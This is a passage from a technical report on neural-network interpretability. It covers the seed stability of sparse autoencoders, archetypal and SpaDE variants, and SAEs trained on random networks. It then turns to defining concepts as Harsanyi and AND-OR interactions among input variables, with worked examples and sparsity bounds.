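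Stability also depends on the SAE's design. ReLU SAEs with the original penalty were more stable than TopK SAEs, which may help explain why earlier work was more optimistic. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) reports that its training runs were robust, though it compared only two seeds. Agreement between SAEs that looks independent may also come from a shared seed. Paulo and Belrose learned that every SAE in Gemma Scope, a widely used public collection, had started from the same seed. Another team's positive results from matching features across layers in that collection probably depend on the shared seed.

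The 42 percent figure may also overstate the disagreement. Suppose one SAE describes a plane with two perpendicular vectors, and another uses the same pair rotated by 50 degrees. The cosine between matching vectors is 0.64, so neither unit counts as shared, although both pairs span the same plane. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) reports this pattern in a synthetic model, where SAEs recovered the right subspaces but divided them differently with each seed.

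They also estimated, for SAEs on several language models, how likely each unit was to reappear in another run. Stable units carried most of the information needed to reconstruct activations and predict text. Unstable units had little effect individually and mostly responded to rare surface features of the text. A researcher could keep only the units that reappear, but would lose whatever concept the unstable units represent together. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) warns that SAEs can behave alike without having the same features.

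### Making the runs agree

One response is to train SAEs to agree. Paulo and Belrose mention work by Marks and colleagues, who trained two TopK SAEs with different seeds, forced their features to align, and found that this improved them. Agreement between the two runs is no longer independent evidence that the features are right, because the training rewarded it.

*Archetypal SAE* (Fel, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) instead restricts where the dictionary vectors can be. Each vector must be a weighted average of real activations, with non-negative weights that add up to one. In the previous section, crops showing a wheel, a window and both had the activations (3, 1), (1, 3) and (4, 4), and infinitely many pairs of concept vectors could reconstruct them. Weighted averages of these activations fill the triangle between them, which excludes the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1). The only two vectors that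 can now reconstruct all three crops exactly without negative coefficients are (3, 1) and (1, 3).

With millions of activations, finding the weights would be impractical. Fel and colleagues therefore first use k-means to reduce the activations to 32,000 centres. The relaxed version of their method also lets each vector move a short distance away from the weighted average:

D = WC + Λ,

where the rows of C are the centres, W contains the weights and Λ the small deviations. They compared designs on DINOv2, an image network, using dictionaries of 2,000 vectors. Stability is the average cosine between matched vectors from different runs:

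| Method | Variance explained | Stability |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU SAE | 83.9% | 0.71 |
| TopK SAE | 89.5% | 0.54 |
| Convex non-negative factorisation | 55.5% | 0.93 |
| Relaxed archetypal SAE | 89.3% | 0.93 |

The archetypal SAE thus combines the stability of the older method with the accuracy of TopK. But some of the stability may come from how the dictionary is initialized. In the published pseudocode, each dictionary vector starts at one of the centres, so runs with the same centres start with the same dictionary.

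Stable vectors might still represent the wrong concepts, so Fel and colleagues also made collages of four objects, drawn from sets of 9 to 20, and tested whether single SAE units could detect each object. For DINOv2, average accuracy was 81 percent with TopK and 94 percent with the relaxed archetypal SAE. A unit that is never active would be right 56 to 80 percent of the time, depending on the size of the set, so the improvement is larger than it may seem.

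The method still depends on the data. If every crop with a wheel also showed part of a window, no activation or weighted average of activations would represent a wheel alone. The SAE would then find the same mixture of wheel and window in every run.

### SAEs on networks that have learned nothing

If SAE units represent concepts a network has learned, descriptions of those units should be much worse for a network that has learned nothing. Heap and colleagues tested this by training TopK SAEs on Pythia language models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on versions of the same models with random weights. Some of the random versions kept the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent each token at the input. As a control, they also used the trained model but gave every occurrence of a token a new random vector.

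A language model wrote descriptions for 100 units from each SAE. It then received texts with certain tokens highlighted and used the description to judge whether the highlighting matched the unit's activity. In many settings, trained and random networks had similar scores, while the control scored close to chance. Standard measures of reconstruction were also broadly similar for trained and random networks. Among smaller models, the descriptions were noticeably worse for random networks than for trained ones, but the gap was narrower in larger models.

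The control suggests that this happens because the token "lion" enters even a random network with the same vector every time, and the random layers transform that vector without erasing it. An SAE can therefore have a unit accurately described as "the word lion", but the description is of the text rather than anything the network has learned. Heap and colleagues add that such an SAE could even be faithful, because a random network does perform the simple computation of preserving the structure of its input.

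The trained and random networks differed in how many different tokens activated a unit. The entropy of a unit's activity across tokens is 0 bits if only "lion" activates it, and 3 bits if eight tokens activate it equally. Entropy increased in the later layers of trained networks, as one would expect if the units became more abstract, but stayed low in random networks. SAEs may therefore still find learned features in trained networks, but a good average score for the descriptions is not enough to show that they do.

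### The geometry each design assumes

The choice of encoder also determines which concepts an SAE can find. Suppose a layer represents temperature along a line, with "cold" at 1, "warm" at 2 and "hot" at 3. A ReLU unit is active on one side of a flat boundary, which on a line means above or below some point. Any unit that is active for "warm" is therefore also active for "cold" or "hot". If the three are equally common, at most half of the inputs that activate the unit are "warm".

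Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) show in *Projecting Assumptions* that ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs both rely on the assumption that a flat boundary can separate each concept from all the others. In a TopK SAE, whether a unit is active also depends on the values of the other units, so the region where it is active can have a more flexible shape. But TopK relies on the assumption that concepts differ in angle and all need the same number of dimensions.

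They tested these assumptions on artificial clusters of points, each representing a concept. The F1 score combines the share of a unit's activity that is correct with the share of the concept it covers, and a perfect score is 1. ReLU and JumpReLU units scored 1 on a cluster that a flat boundary could separate, but never above 0.5 on a cluster that it could not. In another test, five clusters had 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126 dimensions. TopK explained 80 percent of a cluster's variance only when k was larger than the number of dimensions in that cluster, so no small k worked for all five.

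Hindupur and colleagues then designed an SAE called SpaDE for concepts like these. Its encoder stores prototypes and measures the squared distance from the activation to each one. It converts the distances into coefficients, most of them zero, that add up to one. With prototypes at 1, 2 and 3 on the temperature line and a scaling factor of 1, the activation 2 gives the coefficients 0, 1 and 0, so "warm" now has its own unit. The activation 2.25 gives 0, 0.75 and 0.25, and 0.75 × 2 + 0.25 × 3 recovers the original 2.25.

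SpaDE scored 1 on both artificial clusters. Its units were also the best match for parts of speech in a small language model and object classes in DINOv2. However, people had chosen these concepts, and the experiments considered only mutually exclusive ones, which suit a method that divides space by distance. Hindupur and colleagues do not claim that SpaDE is best in general, and they note that it can split a concept into overly specific cases and assumes that concepts are separated by distance. The choice of SAE therefore also determines what shape a concept can have.

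### Concepts that need several units

Some concepts may not correspond to any single unit. An earlier section described Bhalla and colleagues' ring of weekdays. They found that moving a Llama model's activation from "Wednesday" towards "Thursday" smoothly changed the probabilities of its answers, so the ring affects what the model computes.

In synthetic tests with known curves and surfaces, the number of active units determined whether one small group of SAE units described a whole shape or separate units covered parts of it. With too few active units, the SAE broke the shapes into pieces and shared units between unrelated shapes. With about four, small groups captured whole shapes. With more, many redundant units were active at each point, which Bhalla and colleagues call dilution. They found that SAEs on real language models also mix groups that capture whole shapes with units that cover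 only parts. Naming such units one at a time would give a list of fragments. In the synthetic data, they recovered the original shapes by grouping units that tended to be active together or to exclude each other.

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, also allow combinations of units. They define a concept as a set of inputs. People supply one family of sets, such as all the pictures of tigers, and the SAE supplies another, the sets of inputs that activate a unit or several units at once. To learn a concept is then to align a set from the second family with one from the first. They distinguish three degrees of alignment:

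- Detection requires the SAE's set to cover the concept, but it may include other things.
- Separation also requires it to exclude everything else in the data.
- Approximation requires the two sets to match outside the data too, up to a chosen error.

Two ReLU units can separate "warm" on the temperature line if one is active above 1.5 and the other below 2.5, because only "warm" activates both. No such combination can separate "extreme temperature" (cold or hot), because any ReLU unit active at both cold (1) and hot (3) is also active at warm (2). In general, a concept can be separated this way only if its convex hull, the smallest region without dents or holes that contains it, does not touch any of the other data. Zhang and colleagues prove that suitable units exist whenever this condition holds, but not that training will find them.

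Under their definition, a unit that responds to tigers and cars has a definite concept that people have no word for. The definition doesn't resolve the ambiguity of the wolf and snow photographs, because "wolf" and "snow" are the same set if the data always show them together. Approximation would distinguish the two, but only if someone specifies which activations outside the data belong to each concept.

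### Finding concepts nobody specified

SAEs have done poorly when people already knew which concept they wanted. Peng and colleagues describe a study by Kantamneni and colleagues with 113 tasks, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player. Classifiers that used SAE units did no better than those that used the activations directly. Wu and colleagues tested 500 concepts and found that simple methods detected them better than SAEs did. Asking a model to mention a concept also worked better than increasing the activity of an SAE unit. After these results, an interpretability team at Google DeepMind gave SAE research a lower priority.

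Peng and colleagues reply that these tests use SAEs for the wrong task. A reconstruction cannot contain more information about a concept than the original activation, so a classifier trained on labels for that concept should be hard to beat. But somebody has to think of the concept before training the classifier, while an SAE can suggest concepts that nobody had in mind. In one study they cite, researchers used SAEs to look for concepts that predict how many people click on a news headline. The SAE units included "protests or actions of dissent" and "economic inequality". Peng and colleagues also cite increasingly positive results for SAEs on known concepts, so they don't regard the comparison as settled.

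For this use, SAEs do not need to find a unique set of concepts. If a unit leads researchers to suspect that headlines about protests get more clicks, they can label new headlines and test the claim without the SAE. Training with another seed might produce other concepts, which is a reason to train several SAEs. The headline test measures how readers respond to headlines, so it does not show that the network relies on the concept. A concept's absence from the list also does not show that the network lacks it, since an SAE with a larger dictionary or another seed might have found it.

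## Concepts as interactions among input variables

Quanshi Zhang's group at Shanghai Jiao Tong University defines concepts through a network's inputs and outputs, whereas clustering, factorisation and sparse autoencoders look for them in a layer's activations. In the group's definition, a concept is a set of input variables, such as the words "take", "it" and "easy", whose joint presence changes the output by an amount that its smaller subsets do not account for. Zhang, Ren and Lou (2026) point out in *Mathematical Principles and Experimental Discoveries of the Emergence of Symbolic Patterns* that such an interaction belongs to the whole network rather than to particular neurons. Changing a layer's coordinates therefore does not affect the interactions, provided the outputs stay the same.

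### Measuring what a set of words adds

Researchers first choose n input variables, such as words or image regions, and a baseline value for each. To mask a variable, they replace it with its baseline value. In a language model, the baseline is usually a fixed vector that replaces the word's embedding. *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference* (Lou, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes this vector as a "no-information state". The vector should represent such a state, but nothing guarantees that it does.

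Let v(T) be the network's output when we keep only the variables in the set T and mask the rest. If N is the set of all variables, v(N) is the output for the original input, and v(∅) is the output when we mask everything. The output has to be a single number, and for a classifier researchers often use the log odds log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability of the correct class. With n variables there are 2ⁿ masked inputs, counting the original.

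Ren, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Defining and Quantifying the Emergence of Sparse Concepts in DNNs*, measure the effect of a set S with the Harsanyi dividend, which comes from game theory. There it measures what a group of players achieves together beyond what its smaller groups achieve:

I(S) = Σ_{T⊆S} (−1)^{|S|−|T|} v(T),

where |S| is the number of variables in S. For a single variable this is v({i}) − v(∅), and for a pair it is v({i, j}) − v({i}) − v({j}) + v(∅). (Li and Zhang (2023), in *Defining and Quantifying AND-OR Interactions for Faithful and Concise Explanation of DNNs*, write L for the smaller set and print v(S) where they mean v(L). Taken literally, their formula would give 0 for every non-empty set.)

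Suppose a network scores how positive a sentence is, and we apply it to "take it easy". The outputs are invented:

| Words kept | Output v | Effect I |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 |
| take | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| it | 0 | 0 |
| easy | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| take, it | 0.1 | 0 |
| take, easy | 0.5 | 0 |
| it, easy | 0.4 | 0 |
| take, it, easy | 2.0 | 1.5 |

The pairs have no effect of their own, because the output for each pair is the sum of its two words' separate contributions. For all three words, the formula gives 2.0 − (0.1 + 0.5 + 0.4) + (0.1 + 0 + 0.4) − 0 = 1.5. The phrase therefore adds 1.5 to the score, and masking any of its words removes that amount.

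### Why the effects always add up

The effects of all the sets inside T add up to v(T). For "take" and "easy", for example, 0 + 0.1 + 0.4 + 0 = 0.5. To prove this in general, we insert the definition of I(S) into the sum and collect the terms that contain v(L) for some set L inside T. Suppose T has k more variables than L. A set S that lies between them contains L and m of these k variables. There are C(k, m) such sets, and in each of them v(L) has the sign (−1)ᵐ. Its total coefficient is

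Σ_{m=0}^{k} C(k, m)(−1)ᵐ = (1 − 1)ᵏ,

which is 0 unless k = 0. With two extra variables, for instance, the coefficient is 1 − 2 + 1 = 0. Only v(T) remains.

No other set of numbers has this property. The effect of the empty set must be v(∅). Then v({i}) determines the effect of each single variable, the outputs for pairs determine the effects of pairs, and so on, because each equation has only one new unknown.

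Zhang's group calls this property universal matching and treats it as proof that the explanation is faithful. In this report's terms, it is perfect fidelity on the masked versions of one input. But the property holds for any function, including a network with random weights, so it is no evidence about what the network has learned. Lou and colleagues describe the calculation as a Möbius transform, which reversibly converts 2ⁿ outputs into 2ⁿ effects.

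The same caution applies to a comparison by Ren, Li and colleagues. For a network trained on census data, the dividends reproduced the masked outputs with a mean squared error of 8.5 × 10⁻¹², compared with 55.6 for Shapley values. The first figure is rounding error, and Shapley values are unlikely to match all the outputs because there is only one per variable. Showing that a few of the 2ⁿ effects are enough to reproduce the outputs would be more informative, and the next section considers whether they are.

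Masking does help with the photographs of wolves in snow. If the two input variables are the wolf region and the snow region, masking produces the combinations that the photographs lack. Let the output be 1 when the unit is active and 0 otherwise. The rule "wolf" then gives an effect of 1 for the wolf region alone, "snow" gives 1 for the snow region alone, and "wolf and snow" gives 1 for the pair. "Wolf or snow" gives 1 for each region and −1 for the pair. However, a photograph with a grey patch in place of the wolf differs from a photograph of an empty snowfield, and the network may respond to the patch. As with a prototype's patch, an effect for the wolf region also does not show which of the region's properties matters.

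Rules A and B in the section on distillation both flag a photograph that shows a wheel or a window but not both, so masking can't distinguish between them. Under either rule, the effects are 1 for the wheel, 1 for the window and −2 for the pair. Interactions describe how the output depends on the input variables, but they don't show which intermediate steps the network takes.

### How the effects relate to Shapley values

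We can calculate Shapley values by dividing each effect equally among the variables in its set:

φᵢ = Σ_{S∋i} I(S) / |S|.

"Take" gets 0.1 + 1.5/3 = 0.6, "it" gets 0.5 and "easy" gets 0.4 + 0.5 = 0.9, for a total of 2.0. The words share the phrase's 1.5 equally because the Shapley value averages over all the orders in which we can add them. The 1.5 appears only when we add the last word, and each word is last in a third of the orders. We can tell from the dividends, but not from the Shapley value of 0.5, that "it" matters only as part of the phrase.

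Other measures of interaction also redistribute the dividends. The Shapley interaction index for "take it" is 0 + 1.5/2 = 0.75, although the pair's own effect is 0. The Shapley-Taylor index, when limited to single words and pairs, gives each of the three pairs an equal share of the 1.5, or 0.5. Someone who used either index might conclude that the network has a concept "take it". The uniqueness proof excludes these measures only if we require the effects to add up to the output for every masked input.

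Ren, Li and colleagues compared the measures on functions whose interactions they knew, such as

y = x₁x₃ + x₃x₄x₅ + x₄x₆,

where each variable is 0 or 1. On one collection of such functions, the sets with the largest dividends matched the known ones perfectly, with an overlap ratio of 1.00, compared with 0.61 for the Shapley interaction index. But with baseline values of 0, the dividends of a sum of products are simply its coefficients, so this result was certain in advance. Tests on networks that they trained to reproduce known functions are more informative. There the overlap was 0.97 and 0.98 for the dividends, and 0.87 and 0.90 for the interaction index.

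### When either word is enough

The Harsanyi dividend describes an AND relationship, because the effect appears only when all the variables in the set are present. Li and Zhang give an example that doesn't fit this description well. In "I think this movie is boring and disappointing", either adjective is enough to make the review negative. If the output is 0 without the adjectives and −1 with either or both, the AND effects are −1 for each adjective and −1 + 1 + 1 + 0 = +1 for the pair. The positive effect corrects for counting the negative effect twice, and few people would recognise it as a concept.

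Li and Zhang therefore add OR interactions, whose effect appears when at least one variable in the set is present. For a non-empty set S,

I_or(S) = −Σ_{L⊆S} (−1)^{|S|−|L|} v(N \ L),

where N \ L contains all variables except those in L. For the two adjectives, this gives v(N) − v({disappointing}) = −1 + 1 = 0 for "boring" alone and also 0 for "disappointing" alone. For the pair it gives −(−1 + 1 + 1 + 0) = −1. A single OR effect now replaces three AND effects.

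OR effects also satisfy universal matching, since v(T) equals v(∅) plus the sum of the effects of all sets that share at least one variable with T. *Defining and Extracting Generalizable Interaction Primitives from DNNs* (Chen, Lou and colleagues, 2024) notes that an OR interaction is an AND interaction with the masked and unmasked states swapped.

OR effects alone would be just as awkward for other inputs. To reproduce the 1.5 that "take it easy" adds as a phrase, we would need seven OR effects: +1.5 for each word, −1.5 for each pair and +1.5 for all three. These add up to 1.5 when all the words are present and 0 when any word is missing.

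### Dividing the output between AND and OR

A network may rely on both kinds of relationship, so Li and Zhang divide its output into two parts, v(T) = v_and(T) + v_or(T). They explain the first part with AND effects and the second with OR effects. Chen, Lou and colleagues write the division as

v_and(T) = ½v(T) + γ_T and v_or(T) = ½v(T) − γ_T,

with one adjustable number γ_T for each masked input. An algorithm chooses these numbers to minimise the total absolute effect, Σ|I_and(S)| + Σ|I_or(S)|. For the two adjectives, three possible divisions are:

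| Division | AND effects | OR effects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything in the AND part | −1, −1, +1 | none | 3 |
| Half in each part (every γ_T is 0) | −0.5, −0.5, +0.5 | −0.5 | 2 |
| Everything in the OR part | none | −1 | 1 |

The algorithm would choose the last one. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) still uses this objective.

The combined effects reproduce every masked output however we divide it:

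v(T) = v(∅) + Σ_{∅≠S⊆T} I_and(S) + Σ_{S∩T≠∅} I_or(S).

*Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (2026) derives this formula and compares its two sides for several language models. But there are now about twice as many unknown effects as outputs, so universal matching no longer determines the effects. The uniqueness proof still holds for each part separately once someone has chosen the division. The choice of concepts therefore depends on the preference for a small total.

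This preference does not always give a unique answer. With all the words present, every effect is active, so the effects must add up to v(N) − v(∅). Their total absolute size can't be smaller than the size of this difference, and any explanation whose effects all have the same sign reaches the minimum. For "take it easy", the minimum is 2.0, and at least two explanations reach it:

- "Take" adds 0.1, "easy" adds 0.4 and the whole phrase adds 1.5.
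- "Easy" adds 0.3, "take and easy" adds 0.1, "take or easy" adds 0.1 and the whole phrase adds 1.5.

Both explanations match all eight outputs. They can differ because an effect of 0.1 for each of two words gives the same outputs as 0.1 when at least one of the words is present and another 0.1 when both are. Counting non-zero effects would favour the first explanation, which has three, over the second, which has four. As with the wheels and windows, the way we measure sparsity affects which concepts we find.

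Ties may be common in practice. Chen, Lou and colleagues ran the optimisation twice on the same sentence and the same BERT network, with different starting values for γ. The 100 strongest interactions from each run overlapped by only 21 percent. They attribute this to separate local minima with similar losses. However, the objective is a sum of absolute values of linear expressions, so it is convex and every local minimum is also a global minimum. The runs must therefore have reached different solutions with the same loss, or stopped before reaching a minimum.

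One proposal is to analyse several networks together and choose the divisions that give strong interactions to the same sets of input variables in each network. This adds a reason to prefer one solution, but a network's concepts may then depend on which other networks researchers include. A later section covers how far interactions recur across networks.

Researchers usually also allow a small mismatch between the explanation and the network, and they have to choose its maximum size. An effect for ten variables adds and subtracts 1,024 outputs, so if each output contains independent noise with variance σ², the effect contains noise with variance 1,024σ². Zhang and colleagues let the explanation differ from the network by up to 2 percent of the average difference between the output for an original input and the output for a fully masked one.

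Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that AND and OR interactions are not the only way to represent what a network has learned. The network that flags a wheel or a window but not both could be described by a single "exactly one" interaction with an effect of 1, but the set of AND and OR interactions does not include such a term.

### Learning the baseline values

Masking an image region with black may remove a bird's beak but add a dark square with sharp edges. Blurring the region adds fewer edges but may leave part of the beak visible. If so, some of the effect of "forehead, eyes and beak" remains after we blur the beak, and we attribute it to "forehead and eyes".

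Ren, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Can We Faithfully Represent Absence States to Compute Shapley Values*, illustrate the problem with the function

f(p, q) = w(p − 2)(q − 3)

and the input p = 3, q = 4. With baseline values of 2 and 3, masking either variable makes the function 0. There is then one effect, w for the pair, and each variable has a Shapley value of w/2. With baseline values of 1 and 1, the outputs and effects are:

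| Variables kept | Output | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| none | 2w | 2w |
| p | −2w | −4w |
| q | −w | −3w |
| p and q | w | 6w |

One interaction has become four terms, and the Shapley values are now −w and 0. With m wrong baseline values, a single product of this kind can become as many as 2ᵐ terms. Checking for universal matching cannot reveal the mistake, because in both cases the effects exactly reproduce the masked outputs they were computed from.

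Ren, Zhou and colleagues therefore define the best baseline values as those that give the fewest salient interactions (those whose absolute effect exceeds a threshold). Checking every set of input variables would take too long for large inputs. Wrong baseline values tend to create extra effects for small sets, so their algorithm instead reduces quantities that reflect those effects. On 100 synthetic functions with known baseline values of 0 or 1, it found values on the correct side of 0.5 for 98.1 to 98.7 percent of the variables. On another group of functions, it did so for 86.9 to 91.8 percent of the 61 variables, out of 92, whose correct values the researchers could determine.

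For images there is no known answer. The researchers masked random parts of 20 images from each of two collections and measured the total strength of the remaining and newly created effects. They subtracted the strength found in white noise and divided by the strength in the original image, so lower numbers are better:

| Baseline values | Handwritten digits | Small colour photographs |
|---|---|---|
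| Zero | 1.17 | 0.66 |
| Average over images | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| Blurred image | 0.42 | 0.73 |
| Values that fit the unmasked regions | 0.38 | 0.40 |
| Learned | 0.22 | 0.12 |

The learned baseline values are best on both datasets, but the comparison favours them because the algorithm learns them by reducing effects closely related to those being measured. More surprisingly, the average is the best of the simpler choices for digits and the worst for photographs, which suggests that no simple baseline suits every network.

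Choosing baseline values to make effects weak can also produce an empty explanation. If the baseline value of every word were the word itself, masking would change nothing, so all non-empty sets would have an effect of 0 and the match would still be perfect. Using the same baseline values for many different inputs makes this less likely. Ren, Li and colleagues also start from each variable's mean and limit the squared distance from it to 1 percent of the variable's variance. This prevents the empty explanation, but the result then depends on the mean being a reasonable way to represent absence.

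### What counts as a variable and an output

The effects also depend on which parts of the input we choose to mask. Suppose we use only "take" and "it" as variables and leave "easy" in place. The outputs are 0.4 with neither word, 0.5 with only "take", 0.4 with only "it" and 2.0 with both. The pair now has an effect of 2.0 − 0.5 − 0.4 + 0.4 = 1.5, so the same network on the same sentence seems to encode "take it" instead of "take it easy".

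Researchers often have to choose which input variables to analyze, because each additional variable doubles the number of masked inputs. Ten variables require 1,024 masked inputs, and twenty require over a million. For language models, Zhang and colleagues select ten meaningful words or phrases by hand. For images, they divide an early layer's activations into 25 blocks and use the ten with the highest average activation. As Chen, Lou and colleagues acknowledge, the explanation then covers only interactions among the selected variables, while the rest of the input stays unmasked.

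For text, one must also choose whether the input variables are tokens or words. Language models differ in how they split words into tokens. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Knowledge Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of "Elements", which is one token in LLaMA-7B and two in a small GPT-2 model. It uses words as variables, which makes the models easier to compare, but the explanation then omits any interaction between the two parts of "Elements".

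The choice between two valid output scales can even create an interaction in the same network. Suppose the log odds of a positive review are 0 without two words, 1 with only one of them and 2 with both. The words then have no joint effect on this scale. If we use probabilities instead, the outputs are 0.50, 0.73 and 0.88, and the pair has an effect of 0.88 − 0.73 − 0.73 + 0.50 = −0.08.

### The And-Or graph

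A list of interactions may contain the same words many times. Ren, Li and colleagues shorten it with an And-Or graph. They first remove weak interactions one at a time, always choosing the one whose removal least harms the match with the masked outputs. The bottom level of the graph contains the input variables. The AND nodes above them represent the remaining interactions, and the top node adds the effects of the active ones. They call the top node a noisy OR, but it is unrelated to the OR interactions that Li and Zhang introduced later. This graph contains only AND interactions.

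The algorithm then looks for groups of variables that several interactions share. In "take it slow and easy", suppose "take, it, slow" and "take, it, easy" each have an effect of 1. We could add a node for "take it" and describe the interactions as "take it" with "slow" and "take it" with "easy". The algorithm adds such a node if it reduces the description length

L = −κ Σ_m p(m) log p(m) − E_S[Σ_{m∈S} log p(m)].

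Here m runs over the nodes used to describe interactions. The probability p(m) is proportional to the total strength of the interactions that directly contain m, and κ is 10 divided by the total strength of all interactions. The first term measures the complexity of the set of nodes, and the second is the average length of the description of an interaction in terms of these nodes, weighted by the interaction's strength. With natural logarithms, adding "take it" reduces L from 10.6 to 7.3.

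In one example, a network misclassified a sentence's linguistic acceptability. The graph showed that "she was", which is correct by itself, had lowered the sentence's score. An engineer could check this by masking the two words separately and together. The shared nodes are harder to check this way. A node for "take it" shortens the graph, but the pair may have no effect of its own, as in the first example, and the network may never represent it separately from the longer phrases.

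## When a few interactions are enough

Universal matching holds for every function, so we can learn about a particular network only from the number of interactions needed for the match. To match random outputs for all 1,024 masked versions of a ten-word input, we would need practically all 1,024 interaction effects. If a few dozen interactions reproduce a network's outputs, the network differs from a random function in a way that needs explaining. Ren, Li and colleagues found that 10 to 100 interactions were usually enough for an approximate match, and that networks trained to resist adversarial examples needed fewer.

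Sparsity is weaker evidence than it may seem, because a function that adds up a fixed score for each word has at most ten effects on a ten-word input, whether or not the scores make sense. A comparison with untrained networks, like the one Heap and colleagues made for sparse autoencoders, would help show how much of the sparsity comes from learning.

### Conditions that limit the interactions

Ren, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Interaction Primitives*, looked for conditions under which a network's interactions have to be sparse. They call the number of variables in an interaction its order. Let ū_m be the average of v(S) − v(∅) over all sets S of m variables, which is the average gain in output from showing m of the n variables. The conditions are:

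- Every interaction above some order M, where M is smaller than n, has an effect of 0.
- The average gain ū_m never falls as m increases.
- Masking lowers the average gain no faster than a power of the number of variables shown. If m′ is smaller than m, then ū_m′ ≥ (m′/m)ᵖ · ū_m for some positive p.

Ren, Gao and colleagues argue that all three conditions are common. They regard an interaction among 100 words, which would vanish if any one word were masked, as overfitting. Networks also have to classify partly hidden objects in practice, so their confidence should grow as more of the object becomes visible and shouldn't collapse when part of it is covered. Showing half the variables preserves at least half the average gain when p = 1, and at least 35 percent when p = 1.5.

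The proof uses a link between these averages and the effects. A set of m variables contains C(m, k) sets of order k, so

ū_m = Σ_{k=1}^{m} C(m, k) · a_k,

where a_k is the average effect of all the sets of order k. For the invented scores of "take it easy" in the previous section, this gives:

| Words shown | Average gain ū | Average effect of sets of this order |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
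| 2 | 0.33 | 0 |
| 3 | 2.00 | 1.50 |

If ū rose in equal steps, the average effect of every order above the first would be 0. Such an effect can be large only if the steps differ greatly in size, as they do here, where the step from two words to three is much larger than the earlier ones. Masking one word removes five sixths of the average gain, so this example also needs a p of at least 4.4.

The conditions restrict how ū can bend. It never falls, it never exceeds mᵖ · ū₁, and it contains no terms above order M. From this, Ren, Gao and colleagues derive an expression for A_k, the sum of all the effects of order k. If p is between 1 and 2, it is

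A_k = (λ_k n^{p+δ} + b_k) · ū₁, with |λ_k| ≤ 1 and |b_k| < n.

Larger values of p add powers of n. If we ignore δ, the sum grows roughly like nᵖ, while the number of possible sets grows much faster at higher orders. With 100 variables and p = 1.5, nᵖ is 1,000, but there are 3.9 million sets of four variables. However, δ can make the bound much looser, because the upper limit on δ grows as a weighted sum of the λ_k approaches zero, and the proof shows only that this sum is not exactly zero.

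### What cancellation hides

A small sum does not imply a small number of effects, because positive and negative effects can cancel. Ren, Gao and colleagues therefore define η_k as the sum of the effects of order k divided by the sum of their absolute values. If R_k is the number of interactions of order k whose absolute effect is at least τ, then

R_k ≤ |A_k| / (τ · |η_k|).

Suppose an order has 40 effects of +1 and 35 effects of −1. The effects sum to 5 and their absolute values sum to 75, so η is 5/75. With τ = 1, the bound is 5 × 15 = 75, which equals the number of interactions. In general, |A_k| / |η_k| is the sum of the absolute effects, and dividing it by τ gives an upper bound on how many of them can reach τ.

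Calculating η requires already knowing the effects. The theorem therefore explains why interactions are sparse when their effects don't cancel much, but the averages alone are not enough to predict how many there are. Ren, Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the bound is much higher when effects almost cancel, but add that it stays far below the number of possible sets unless η is exponentially small.

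### Counts in three language models

They tested the conditions on three language models, OPT-1.3B, LLaMA-7B and Aquila-7B, using 1,000 passages from SQuAD, a collection of questions about Wikipedia articles. The models received at least the first 30 words of each passage and predicted the next word. They masked only ten selected words, which gives 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible interactions, and counted an interaction as salient if its effect exceeded 5 percent of the strongest interaction's effect.

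| Model | Inputs whose average gain never falls | Average number of salient interactions | Average bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B | 89.87% | 28.7 | 197.8 |
| LLaMA-7B | 84.52% | 50.5 | 293.2 |
| Aquila-7B | 87.46% | 30.1 | 184.2 |

The average p was around 0.9 to 1.5. The bounds are four to seven times higher than the counts, but well below 1,024. The counts vary widely between inputs. For OPT-1.3B, the standard deviation is 52, almost twice the average.

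Several choices made these results more likely. The researchers discarded inputs for which the model predicted a word like "the", and those for which showing all ten words raised the output by less than 1, 2 or 3, depending on the model. Inputs whose output barely rises are probably more likely to violate the second condition. The researchers also set M to 9, so with ten words the first condition excludes only the interaction among all ten. That condition is therefore easy to accept but contributes little to the bound.

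The inputs that violated the second condition had somewhat more salient interactions, averaging 43, 80 and 66 for the three models. These numbers are still small, so the condition isn't necessary for sparsity. Something the theorem does not cover must also keep the number of interactions low.

### Parity and noise

Some functions have no short list of AND interactions. Suppose that a network outputs 1 if we show an odd number of words and −1 if we show an even number, a rule known as parity. With three words, the outputs and effects are:

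| Words shown | Output | Effect of each set of this size |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | −1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | −1 | −4 |
| 3 | 1 | 8 |

For all three words, the effects add up to −1 + 3 × 2 − 3 × 4 + 8 = 1, as they should. No set has an effect of 0. The effects double in size with each additional word because each new order must reverse the output predicted from the lower orders. Parity violates the second condition, since the average output keeps going up and down.

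With ten words, the effect of the full set is −1,024, although the output always stays between −1 and 1. Parity also shows a weakness of the 5 percent threshold. The threshold would be 51.2, so only the 386 sets with six or more words would count as salient. A single word's effect would count as negligible, even though it is 2, as large as the output's whole range.

Ren, Gao and colleagues trained a small network to judge whether strings of ten digits contained an odd number of ones. It classified all 1,000 training strings correctly, and p was between 9.9 and 19.7. With n = 10, even the lower value makes nᵖ almost 8 billion, so the bound is useless. They argue that parity is not a typical classification task because it contains no patterns to detect. But the rule is easy to state in words, so a long list of interactions can describe a simple computation. The network that flags a wheel or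 a window but not both applies the same rule to two variables.

Noise also destroys sparsity, because each effect combines many outputs and accumulates their noise. If the noise in each output is independent and has a standard deviation of 0.01, the noise in an effect of order ten has a standard deviation of 0.32. Most effects that would otherwise be 0 become nonzero, and the noise is largest in the highest-order effects.

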